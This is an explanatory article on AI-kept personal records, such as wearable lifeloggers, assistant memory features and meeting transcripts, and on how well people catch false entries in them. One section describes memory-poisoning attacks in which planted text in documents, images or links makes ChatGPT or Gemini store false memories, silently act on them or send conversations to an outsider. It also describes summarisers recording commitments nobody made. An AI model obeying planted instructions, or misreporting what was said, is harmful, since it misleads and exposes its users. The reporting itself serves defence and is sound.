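# AI-kept personal records and people's ability to notice false entries

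## What do AI-kept records of a life contain?

An AI-kept record is a log, transcript, summary or stored "memory" that an AI system makes or maintains about a person's life. The system adds most of the entries automatically, whereas a diary holds what its owner chose to write down. The owner of an AI-kept record consults it by asking questions in ordinary language, such as what the doctor said about the dose or who promised to book the venue. Some products keep only a few facts about each user, while total-recall assistants keep most of what their users say, see or do.

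These records contain errors, and someone with access to one can also change it deliberately. A false entry is an item in a record describing something that did not happen or that nobody said, whatever its cause. An inserted entry is a false entry that someone, such as an experimenter or an attacker, added on purpose. An owner who notices a false entry can often correct it in a minute, but one who misses it may pay a bill she never agreed to or take the wrong dose. Much of the harm therefore depends on how well people notice false entries, and on whether habitually relying on the record makes them worse at it.

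### The products as of December 2026

Wearable recorders produce the fullest record of a person's daily life. This continuous, mostly automatic record is usually called a lifelog. Amazon, which bought the startup Bee in 2025, began selling the Bee Frontier in October 2026. It is a $74.99 wristband with two microphones, a button and a light that shows when it is listening. Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, reports that buyers get 14 days of memory and summaries free, can pay $11.99 a month for more, and can reach the record through an app or Amazon's Echo devices. The Looki L1, on sale since August 2025, is a wearable camera. Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026), in *Black Mirror?*, report that it saves short clips when it detects a change in the wearer's surroundings or activity, and that generative AI then turns the clips into a daily summary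 and a searchable archive.

Meta became the latest large company to join on 2 December, when it launched the Muse Charm, a $299 pendant with cameras and voice controls (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push*). The owner presses a button to start it, and Meta advertises meeting notes among its uses. In June, Horsey (2026), in *What Meta's Al Pendant Always-on Audio Means for Your Daily Privacy*, had described Meta's plans to test an always-on pendant in 2027, using technology from Limitless, a startup it acquired in 2025.

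Chat assistants keep less detailed records, but of far more people. An assistant's memory feature stores facts about the user and reuses them in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, the first version of ChatGPT's memory appeared in April 2024 and relied on strong cues, such as a user's instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Since April 2025, a background process has also used past chats to write memories without the user asking. The 2026 version revises memories over time, so the planned trip becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the date has passed. It might make the same revision if the user had cancelled the trip and never mentioned it again.

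The other big assistants work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is on by default for free users and individual subscribers, and it saves topics during a chat without being asked. Users of all these products can inspect what the assistant has stored. Google's Gemini has only recently added a page for this. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported in November that Google was rolling out a summary that users can read, edit and delete from, officially for paying adults in the United States.

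AI-kept records also include transcripts of meetings and conversations, usually with a summary. Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet can produce them for video calls, and small recorders can do the same for conversations in person. Plaud, which makes such recorders, has two million users and projected sales of $500 million for 2026, according to *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026). These records can overlap with lifelogging. Amazon found that many customers first used Bee for meetings and lectures, then kept wearing it outside work, where they asked it about commitments they had lost track of and how they were actually spending their time.

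### From a conversation to an answer

In a hypothetical example, Ana wears a total-recall assistant. On 3 March a contractor visits her flat, and they discuss the work and what it might cost, but she agrees to nothing. Some weeks later she asks the assistant what they decided, and it answers that on 3 March she agreed to pay him 4,000 euros.

Most current systems use some version of the same steps to get from recorded talk to an answer. A microphone captures the sound. Speech recognition turns it into text, and a process called diarisation marks which speaker said which words. A language model then goes through the transcript and selects what seems worth keeping. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype for people with memory loss in which the model looks for tasks, appointments, names, instructions and the places where people put things. An hour of talk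 may leave only a few such items. The model writes each one up as a short statement. A sentence like "Ana agreed to pay the contractor 4,000 euros" could first appear at this step, even if no one in the conversation said it.

The system stores the statement in a database with its date and an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Ana asks her question, the software computes an embedding for it and fetches the entries with the closest embeddings. Jawaid and colleagues combine this with a search for matching words, a preference for recent entries and a map of how people and things are connected, because each method alone fails on some kinds of question. A language model then writes a reply from the retrieved entries, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

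Everything up to storage happens in the background, so Ana encounters only the last step. She hears one fluent sentence, which is a new paraphrase of a stored paraphrase of a transcript. It would sound just as fluent if any earlier step had introduced a mistake or a deliberate change.

The owner of an AI recording device often cannot check its record of a conversation against the audio, because the audio was not kept. Amazon says of Bee that "no audio is ever stored". The device processes speech as it arrives and leaves the customer with transcripts and summaries. The reason is privacy, and it is a good one, particularly for the other people in the conversation, who did not buy the device. Systems that work with pictures can discard them to save space. *Gaze Archive* (Ren and Lu, 2025) describes smart glasses that save a scene when the wearer double-taps a ring. A model writes a detailed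 description of whatever the wearer was looking at and a brief one of the background. In the most compact setting, the archive keeps only the text, the time and the location.

Memory features can also leave people without the evidence they need to check an entry. When a Claude user deletes a conversation, the memories made from it remain, even though the conversation may have been the only evidence for them. A correction made in one topic applies to every later conversation, whether or not it is right. Anthropic notes that the audit log on its plans for large organisations does not include individual members' edits to their memories. That log therefore wouldn't help someone check whether a memory had been changed.

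Some products let users trace a record back to its source. Claude links to the original chats when it searches them, and Jawaid and colleagues' system returns the source conversation and its time with each answer. The user still has to follow the link, and in many products it will lead to a transcript that a machine also produced.

Jawaid and colleagues argue that personal records, unlike everything else people ask an AI about, can't be checked elsewhere. A user can look up a doubtful statement about the world, but nobody has published what was said in the user's kitchen, and the assistant is there to make up for the user's own memory. This seems right for the people they have in mind but somewhat too strong for everyone else. In Ana's case, the contractor was also in the room and may have sent a written quote. But he has an interest in the answer, and Ana will look for the quote only if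 something about the 4,000 euros seems odd to her.

### How people came to keep such records

In 1945, long before AI could keep personal records, the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the Memex, a machine that would store a person's documents, photographs and sound recordings on microfilm and let the owner annotate and search them. From the late 1990s Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, scanned his own papers and photographs, and Microsoft's MyLifeBits project built a database to hold them along with his email and phone calls. Another Microsoft group made SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck that took pictures automatically throughout the day. In all of these systems the owner went back to the original records, such as a scanned letter in Bell's archive or a SenseCam photograph.

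Ren and Lu describe continuous visual logs as cluttered with redundant material that makes anything hard to find. Researchers tried to record less, for example by starting the camera only when a sensor on the skin or scalp picked up signs of emotion. Language models removed much of the difficulty because they can read through the logs for the owner. But they also put a written account between the owner and the recording, which is the main reason experience with older lifelogs is only a partial guide to the new ones.

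### What people gain from them

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task, here remembering. An external store is any place outside the head where a person keeps information for later use. A shopping list is an external store, and writing one is offloading. Offloading is neither new nor worrying in itself. Ren and Lu cite the "Google Effect", a tendency to rely on search engines for information instead of memorising it.

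With offloading, the assistant takes over recall, and any check the person makes on its answer relies on recognition. Recall means producing an item from memory unaided, as Ana would if she tried to say what she had settled with the contractor. Recognition means judging whether one has met a presented item before, as she would if she heard "4,000 euros" and considered whether it fitted. Ana may have asked the assistant because her recall had failed.

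Automatic capture still has real benefits. People hear much of what they need to know while they are busy with something else. Jawaid and colleagues give the examples of a dosing interval that a doctor mentions on the way out of the room and a task that a colleague assigns in the last seconds of a meeting. Unlike note-taking, automatic capture doesn't require the listener to realise that the detail matters, stop what they are doing, or write it down correctly.

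The case is stronger for people with memory impairment, because the ability to recognise what is worth remembering is one of the first they lose. About 57 million people had dementia in 2019, and Jawaid and colleagues cite a forecast of 153 million by 2050. They also report that people with memory impairment remembered more of what had happened after looking through their SenseCam pictures, and that Memoro, an audio device that gives short spoken reminders during conversation, raised users' confidence in their recall without making the conversation worse. A wrong reminder could also raise a user's confidence. Jawaid and colleagues base their design on the observation that people with mild cognitive impairment lose the details of recent conversations early but remain comparatively able to act on a detail once someone supplies it. Such an aid can therefore help them, but they may also act on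 a false detail as readily as on a true one.

Some people hope to use AI-kept records as evidence in arguments, as well as to aid memory. Ma and colleagues collected 5,053 public comments about the Looki L1, 2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese, from TikTok, Xiaohongshu, Instagram and YouTube between August and December 2025. Software sorted the comments in each language by topic, and the researchers read and coded a sample from every group. Commenters in both languages thought the device could help people with dementia and other memory problems. The English comments had a further theme, which the researchers label the "evidence machine", in which the device serves as an outside witness in quarrels with partners, friends or colleagues who deny what they said. One commenter wrote "Bad news for gaslighters," and another thought of "the amount of arguments I could win."

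It is hard to tell how common this hope is, because the comments concern one product, many commenters had probably never worn it, and Ma and colleagues give no count for the theme. The comments do show that some people already picture the record as an objective account to set against somebody else's memory. People who see it that way have little reason to check it. English-language commenters also worried about hackers, but the fears in the study are of theft, remote access and spying. None of the comments quoted in the study mentions that a hacker might change the record.

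### Two different claims

If Ana accepts the false figure of 4,000 euros, that doesn't show that the assistant has harmed her memory, though commentary on these products often draws that conclusion. The claim that people miss false entries is separate from the claim that relying on a record makes them miss more. An experimenter can test the first by putting false entries into people's records and counting how many people object. Testing the second also requires a comparison group who had the same conversation without counting on a record and then met the same false statement.

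Suppose 60 of 100 people in Ana's position accept the false entry. This hypothetical result would amply support the claim that people accept false entries, but not the claim that relying on an assistant makes them more likely to do so. If 60 of 100 people who had never relied on an assistant would also accept it, the explanation is that people forget conversations, and reliance has added nothing. If only 40 would, reliance may account for the other 20. The comparison is fair only if both groups see the statement in the same form, because Ana might well doubt a letter from the contractor but believe the same sentence in her own log.

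The remedies also differ. If people would miss the false entry whether or not they relied on the AI, the main remedy is to make better records and give people something to check them against. If relying on the AI makes people miss more false entries, Ana can also try to remember what happened on 3 March before she asks it.

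## How can a falsehood get into the record?

Suppose Ana's log contains the false sentence "Ana agreed to pay the contractor 4,000 euros". The software could have made the mistake on its own, or somebody with her phone could have typed the sentence in. A document she asked the assistant to read could have caused the assistant to add it. The company running the assistant could have had a reason to put it there, or Ana could have changed the record herself and forgotten. Researchers have measured the software's own mistakes in detail, but they know almost nothing about some of the other routes.

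### Errors by the machine

Machine errors need no culprit and no access. They also leave no trace, because a wrong entry looks like any other.

Speech recognition sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke. The best-known figures come from a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper, a model OpenAI released in 2022, to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank. That collection is built around the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. Even a 1% rate is a large risk for a device that transcribes hundreds of stretches of talk a day. Developers have also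 trained other models on Whisper's output, so its errors can spread to them.

The problem is worse when there is no speech at all. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for the same model on a different test set, and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found the fault in newer models too. Four of them wrote text for between 25.2% and 35.5% of files containing only noise, against 4.5% for the study's own system.

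The researchers chose this audio to provoke the error, and a product that discards silence before transcribing should do better. Much of the invented text is also trivial, such as fillers, repeated acknowledgements and phrases that sound like subtitles. In Ana's flat, though, an invented "okay" after the contractor named his price would be enough to put a false acceptance in the record.

A transcript can also have every word right but credit some of them to the wrong person. Engineers measure how well software tracks who is speaking with the diarisation error rate, which is the time the software misses speech, marks noise as speech or names the wrong speaker, divided by the total speech time. In *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested five systems on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages. The best, a commercial service called PyannoteAI, had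 an error rate of 11.2% overall, 6.6% for English and 14.3% for Spanish.

Missed speech caused most of the errors and confusion between speakers came second, so the error rate does not mean that one sentence in nine goes to the wrong speaker. The missed stretches were mostly at the edges of a longer turn and lasted about 350 milliseconds on average, which is still long enough to lose a word like "don't".

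Error rates depend heavily on the room. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) scored seven complete public meetings and found an average error of 3.1% outside Brockton. In Brockton, where the recordings were noisier and people talked over one another, it was 17–22%. These figures may understate the error, because the annotators corrected the software's draft instead of starting from nothing. The errors did little damage to the study, which classified each speaker's role by majority vote over several clips, but Ana's question depends on a single sentence. Error rates are higher still for audio from body-worn cameras, which is probably the closest match to what a pendant picks up. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports 44.7% for it, although speech credited to the wrong person accounts for only 7.7 points of that.

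A total-recall assistant must also recognise the same person from one day to the next. It can do this with a voiceprint, a numerical description of a voice that the software makes when it first hears someone and compares with voices it hears later. If it merges two people, the contractor's promises and Ana's brother's will appear under one name from then on. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested commercial and academic systems on 129 office meetings, the same meetings with added noise, and dinner parties in people's homes. Their score counts missing words, wrong words and words under the wrong name, and requires each person to keep one identity throughout. On average, the best system's errors came to 47% of the words spoken, and the next best system's to 55%.

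Those numbers are probably worse than they would be in everyday use, since every system had only one microphone and people spoke over each other about a third of the time. All three authors also did the work at Foyer, the company behind the winning system. Their reason for caring about names still holds: a misattributed word can attach a commitment to the wrong person, whereas a missing one leaves a gap in the record.

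The language model that writes the summary can add its own errors. A contractor says "we could do the bathroom for about 4,000", Ana says "sounds good, let me think", and the summary records an agreement. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of how language models grade summaries, includes a checklist item against turning suggestions and tentative plans into firm decisions or commitments. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) lists errors including swapped speakers, changed meanings and true details linked to the wrong items. Mistakes from different steps can also combine. In *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025), transcription software sometimes joined a short remark by one person to a longer one by another, and the summariser sometimes completed a sentence from context.

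The rate of such errors is hard to measure because someone has to judge what the speakers meant. When a speaker's view shifts during a conversation, a summary can pass the checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* by reflecting any one of the views expressed. A summary could therefore pass if it reported Ana's "sounds good" and left out her doubts. Such omissions can make an entry misleading even if everything in it is true. Doctors already use AI-written notes, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported in May 2026 on a Yale study in which such notes often omitted important details, including how long a symptom had lasted.

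*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions, points out that summarising can compensate for earlier mistakes in the words or speaker labels, so errors don't necessarily accumulate from one step to the next. A model that reads the whole meeting has more context than one that transcribes a few seconds of audio.

But a summary can also be wrong when the recording and transcript are accurate. The software writes the summary once and may never check it against the transcript again. When Ana asks her question, the assistant finds the summary, which says she agreed, and has no need to open the transcript, where she says she will think about it. Correcting the transcript later would not change the summary until the software rewrote it. So an accurate recording protects Ana only if she or the assistant checks it.

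### Someone with the device or the account

A partner, colleague or employer can change Ana's record without technical skill if they have her unlocked phone, her password or administrator rights over the account. Editing stored memories is an ordinary function of these products, and it works for anyone who is logged in. An intruder could also tell the assistant to remember something false. PC Perspective's *OpenAI’s Long Term Memory Can Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2024) remarked in passing that anyone who gained access to a person's stored ChatGPT history could insert whatever they wanted.

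Products differ in what trace they keep of a change, and the trace may be useless. Anthropic's log does not record every edit, and even a log that did would list the change as Ana's if the intruder had used her phone.

How often people tamper with each other's records in this way is unknown. A victim who doesn't notice the change can't report it, and one who does notice will struggle to show that it wasn't a transcription error or a lapse of her own memory. Most households also have nobody to look for intrusions, as a company's security staff would. A lack of reported cases would therefore be little evidence that tampering is rare. Some of the people who commented on the Looki camera hoped to win arguments with it, and a partner who expects to lose such an argument has a reason to edit the log first.

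### Text planted for the assistant to read

An outsider who has never touched Ana's phone can still tamper with her record by planting text in something she asks the assistant to read. Language models take in documents and instructions as one stream of text, and they sometimes follow instructions they find in a document, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the assistant has a memory feature, the planted text can lead it to store a false "fact" about the user. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

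In *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a shared document or an image could make ChatGPT store dozens of false memories at a time. Web pages worked less reliably, apparently because OpenAI had added some protection there. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger then showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT keep sending a user's conversations to an outsider. Futurism reported that OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from sending the conversations, but that false memories could still be planted.

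In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger similarly got Google's Gemini to store a memory that he is 102 years old and thinks the earth is flat. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. In a statement that Fudzilla reprinted, Google said that the attack relied on tricking someone into summarising a malicious document and that Gemini's memory "has a limited impact on a user session". *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on Gemini, also rated the safety impact of disinformation planted this way as minor. In 2025, the security company Tenable disclosed another way of planting ChatGPT memories. Its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, listed the flaw as unpatched.

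Google gave the attack a low rating partly because it was hard to use at scale. That is a reasonable way for a company to set priorities, but as Rehberger pointed out, it is less reassuring to the one person whose record is wrong. Google also assumed that memory matters little to a conversation, and assistants have since come to rely on it more.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often false memories can be planted in an AI assistant. Each of its 700 test cases paired an ordinary document, such as a news article or a legal filing, with a false memory for the assistant to store. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 in the part of the test about actions. The danger to a particular user therefore depends heavily on which model she has, and could change with the next version.

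An assistant may notify the user when it saves a planted memory. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice in Rehberger's tests, and Gemini also alerted the user, who could then open the list of memories and delete the false one. Such notices help only if they appear and the user reads them. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studied personal agents, assistants that can act on a user's email and files in the background. It showed that a single email could lead an agent to store a false memory without mentioning it in its reply. All these results come from researchers' demonstrations, none of which involved a false memory in an unsuspecting person's account.

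A false stored memory matters more than a false sentence in an ordinary document because it keeps being retrieved in later conversations. Those conversations no longer include the document that planted it, so the model receives the entry in the same form as the true facts about Ana. Pulipaka and colleagues found that once an assistant had fetched a planted memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. One of their examples is a false memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drinks, which could bias any later conversation about shopping.

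David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that the attacker has nothing to do with. By then Ana has no reason to connect the answer with the document. A false memory saved by honest mistake would spread in the same way. The 4,000 euros could turn up in her household budget and again in an email that the assistant drafts to the contractor.

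### Companies with something to gain

Businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to influence what an assistant remembered. They came from 31 companies in fields such as health, finance and law. The companies hid the instruction behind a "Summarize with AI" button or a friendly-looking link, and typically told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. When a user clicks to get a summary, the assistant may also save a memory she didn't ask for.

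This is good evidence that people outside laboratories try to put entries into other people's records. It is weaker evidence about the results, because Microsoft counted attempts. How well they worked varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says that in multiple cases nobody could still reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It has added filters to its assistant, Copilot, and advises users to look through their stored memories and delete any they don't recognise, though it thinks many would not know how to check. Microsoft also sells security software, so it has some interest in people being alarmed. The planted entries promote a company and don't describe a past event, but they still fit the definition of a false entry when the assistant stores something Ana never said as her own wish.

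The assistant's operator could add a false entry without a hidden instruction, because it controls the stored entries, the summariser and the page where Ana inspects her memories. If it changed an entry, she would see no trace unless the operator chose to show her one or the record carried a signature that someone else could check. Microsoft's findings concern outside companies and are not evidence that operators do this. Little is known about whether any operator has.

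An operator's interests can also affect the record without any intention to deceive. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of an AI company, told Axios that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. A summary that reports a clear decision is more satisfying to read than one in which two people discuss a price without agreeing on one.

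### The owner's own edits

Ana can falsify her own record too, for reasons that seem good to her. Google Photos and Apple's devices now include AI photo-editing tools, and other tools can edit a photograph from a written description. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people in Australia to bring personal photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier and edit them with such a tool. The researchers asked them questions as prompts, including whether they wanted to make the photo match their memory better. The participants made 133 edit requests and then discussed the results in interviews.

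All 12 participants cared more about how a moment had felt than about what the camera had captured. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day, but the photo looked overcast, so she added sunshine. She may well have been right about the heat, in which case the edited photo reflects her experience of the day better, even though it misrepresents the sky. The few edits to weather averaged 4.75 out of 5 for realness, where 3 meant as real as the original. Most participants did object to changes that affected a person's identity, especially changes to faces.

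The trouble may come years later, when the owner has forgotten making the edit. Another participant had swapped hats with a friend on a trip and was wearing the friend's hat in a photo. She had the tool replace it with her own, then reflected that if this version stayed on her phone, she might eventually forget the swap. Eight of the 12 participants worried that convincing edits could change their memories. The tool also made changes that nobody had requested. When the same woman removed a crowd from the background of a photo, it also deleted the pier she had used to recognize where she was.

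Wu and colleagues invited people to make these edits, so their study shows why someone might make one but not how often people do so at home. Eight people worried that the edits would change their memories, but the researchers didn't test anyone's memory afterwards. The original file is the most reliable evidence of such an edit, if the owner keeps it. An assistant that later searches her photographs for that day could tell her it was sunny when it was cloudy.

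## What does it take to notice a false entry?

Suppose Ana's assistant wrongly tells her that on 3 March she agreed to pay the contractor 4,000 euros. To catch the error, she has to consider that the answer might be wrong, compare it with what she remembers, and, if the two differ, conclude that the record is wrong rather than her memory. Psychologists and philosophers studied these steps before assistants like hers existed, mostly with eyewitnesses, word lists and thought experiments.

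### Deciding whether to believe the record

In *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*, Arango-Muñoz (2013) describes two decisions people face when they could look something up instead of remembering it. The selection problem is choosing between memory and the outside source, which Ana solved by asking the assistant. The endorsement problem is deciding whether to accept the answer as what really happened or was originally stored. People can also decline to endorse their own memories. For example, a person may reject the words "Sydney is the capital of Australia" even though they came to mind.

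Arango-Muñoz proposes that feelings guide both decisions. People feel confidence or doubt during a memory task, and accept or reject the answer accordingly. Researchers disagree about whether they do so consciously. If Arango-Muñoz is right, Ana has to find the figure odd and take that feeling seriously, but she doesn't need to understand how her assistant makes mistakes.

People may never ask whether to trust an entry in a store they know very well. In a thought experiment from 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who consults his notebook as readily as other people consult their memories. Arango-Muñoz thinks Otto would face the endorsement problem with a phone, unless he came to use it as often as the notebook. An assistant that Ana wears all day is closer to the notebook. Still, people seem to remain somewhat wary even of a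 store they have learned to trust. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), Risko, Kelly and colleagues secretly added a word to lists that people had saved. On average, people were less sure of the added word than of the real ones.

### Comparing the entry with memory

Discrepancy detection means noticing that new information conflicts with one's memory of an event. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, studied it with 24 slides of a staged theft in which a man steals a wallet from a woman's bag. Students watched the slides and then read an account of them, which they were told was to judge a graduate student's writing. The account said the woman's friend had black hair, but the friend's hair in the slides was red.

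When the experimenter asked 120 students straight afterwards whether they had noticed any discrepancies, 12% of the slower readers and 2% of the faster ones mentioned the hair. Careful people might tend to read slowly, so the researchers told another 90 students how fast to read. The hair was mentioned by 11% of those reading slowly and none of those reading quickly. In a last experiment, 180 students chose between red and black hair on a later test. The slow readers were right 63% of the time and the fast readers 48%, about the rate expected from guessing.

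Tousignant and colleagues conclude that people's recollections are more likely to change when they don't immediately detect the conflict. Their experiments support this, but detection was rare. About nine in ten slow readers failed to mention a change to something they had seen minutes before. The readers had no reason to look for errors, and neither does Ana when she asks her assistant a routine question.

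The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that people may be most easily misled when they pay moderate attention. Someone who ignores the account never takes in the false detail, and someone who studies it may notice the conflict, but someone in between absorbs the detail without checking it. If this is right, a person who half-listens to a spoken answer while cooking would be especially likely to accept a false entry.

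An altered detail is also easier to catch, in principle, than an invented event. If the contractor had asked for 3,000 euros and the log listed 4,000, Ana's memory of the lower figure would contradict the entry. If an agreement never took place, she has no true version to remember, so her only evidence may be that the entry feels unfamiliar. That is weak evidence, because people forget many things that did happen.

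She would have much better evidence if she remembered something incompatible with the entry, such as telling the contractor at the door that she would think about it. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) raise the same possibility for word lists in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*. Someone who remembers studying two words one after the other has good reason to doubt a word that now appears between them.

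### Knowing where a memory came from

The figure of 4,000 euros might feel familiar to Ana even though she never agreed to it. Source memory is memory for where information came from, and the standard theory of it is the source monitoring framework, set out in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). An encyclopedia article by Johnson and Mitchell, also called *Source Monitoring*, explains that a memory typically carries no label showing whether the person saw, heard, read or imagined the thing. People infer this from the memory's qualities. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds, places and times, and memories of imagined events tend to include more traces of the thinking that produced them. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so people make mistakes.

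People usually judge the source of a memory quickly and without deliberation. They can also check it slowly, by looking for other memories that bear on the question. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People tend to make the slower check when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when their attention is divided, they have little time or they apply lax standards.

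Ana's memory could contain the same mistake as the record. Johnson and Mitchell write that people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. Likewise, Ana may remember the price and her own "sounds good" and infer an agreement from them, as the assistant's summariser did. The entry would then match her memory, and she wouldn't notice the error.

A false entry is also harder to notice when it is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* describes how people may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Similarly, a household that is having its bathroom redone would find a false entry about an agreement with a contractor plausible.

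The record itself can make a false entry familiar. If the assistant has already put the 4,000 euros into her budget and a draft email, Ana may recognise the figure from there and think she remembers it from the conversation. Risko and colleagues observed a simpler version of this confusion. When people were tested without their saved lists, they wrongly said that 35% of the words from the previous list had been on the final one, but made this mistake with only 4% of new words.

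### Sensitivity and criterion

A person may accept a false entry because she cannot tell it from a true one, or because she tends to accept whatever the record contains. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) describes it as a framework for decisions people make from imperfect evidence, such as whether they have seen a face before.

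Every entry feels familiar to Ana to some degree. True entries feel more familiar on average, but the feelings overlap because she has forgotten some real events and some false entries resemble things that happened. She accepts an entry when its familiarity passes a cut-off. This cut-off is called the criterion, and it is how much evidence a person needs before calling an item true or false. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a person tells true items from false ones, apart from any general leaning towards "yes" or "no".

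Researchers calculate sensitivity from two proportions. The hit rate here is the share of true entries that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false entries that she accepts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. The result is the distance between the average familiarity of true and false entries, assuming both follow bell curves of equal width. The figures in this table are invented.

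| Situation | True entries accepted | False entries accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good memory | 85% | 10% | 2.32 |
| Weaker memory, same cut-off | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| Weaker memory, lower cut-off | 85% | 22% | 1.81 |
| Good memory, much lower cut-off | 97% | 33% | 2.32 |

If Ana's memory weakens and her cut-off stays the same, she accepts no more false entries than before, but she starts to doubt many true ones, which makes the record less useful to her. If she lowers her cut-off until she again accepts 85% of true entries, she also accepts 22% of false ones, more than twice as many as at the start. In the last row, her memory is as good as it was at the start, but her cut-off is so low that she accepts more than three times as many false entries. Someone who counted only the false entries she accepted might wrongly conclude that her memory had got worse.

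Being stricter also means rejecting more genuine entries. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, the people who spotted an inserted word had accepted fewer of the genuine words, even on earlier, unaltered lists. The researchers suggest that these people may have had a stricter criterion for accepting words.

The formula is awkward to use in experiments on tampering. Researchers who insert one false entry per person get a false-alarm rate of 0 or 1 for each person, and z is infinite at both. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, gives a conventional correction, but it depends on the number of trials and can't make one observation informative. These researchers have to compare percentages across groups. They can't tell from one person's answer whether she had a poor memory or a low cut-off.

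### Three ways reliance could make people miss more

Relying on a record could weaken a person's memory of what happened. Risko and colleagues reason that people who expect to have a file later put less effort into remembering its contents. Pereira and colleagues explain that, in signal detection terms, true and false entries then overlap more in how familiar they feel, so sensitivity, the ability to tell them apart, falls. If Ana put less effort into remembering on 3 March, before there was any entry to check, she would later have less to compare the entry with and would be less likely to remember telling the contractor that she wanted to think about it.

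Relying on the device could also give Ana an excuse for not remembering. Most people would expect to remember agreeing to spend 4,000 euros, so having no memory of it ought to make her suspicious. But she can tell herself, "I let the device keep it." Risko and colleagues call this a "forgetting rationale". They draw on a 2007 study by Scoboria and colleagues, who told people that a childhood event was common and that forgetting such events was normal. This made people more likely to believe that the event had happened to them, without giving them a memory of it. *Are memorability judgements suggestible* makes the related point that people's judgements about what is memorable affect how open they are to suggestions about the past.

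Ana may be right that she can't recall a conversation because she has stopped trying to remember them. In that case, her failure to recall an entry is only weak evidence that the entry is false. But if she remembers more than she thinks, she will dismiss a gap that should have worried her. So even a person whose memory is unharmed could miss more false entries.

The third possibility is that people come to trust a store that is usually right. Suppose the assistant has given Ana the correct address, dose and meeting time for months. She may now accept an entry with less support from her own memory than she once would have. Pereira and colleagues describe this as a lower threshold for acceptance, though they also consider that an item may seem more likely to be true simply because it is in the store. They gave participants three ordinary rounds with the saved file before altering it, partly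 so that participants would come to trust it.

Trust can also develop without any loss of memory. A friend who has never worn the device but has heard that it is accurate might believe Ana's log as readily as she does. To learn why people miss false entries, researchers therefore have to vary trust and how hard people try to remember separately.

### How suspicious should an unfamiliar entry make her?

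Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose Ana hears the entry about the 4,000 euros and it feels unfamiliar. The rule is:

odds that the entry is false = odds before × (chance that a false entry feels unfamiliar ÷ chance that a true entry feels unfamiliar)

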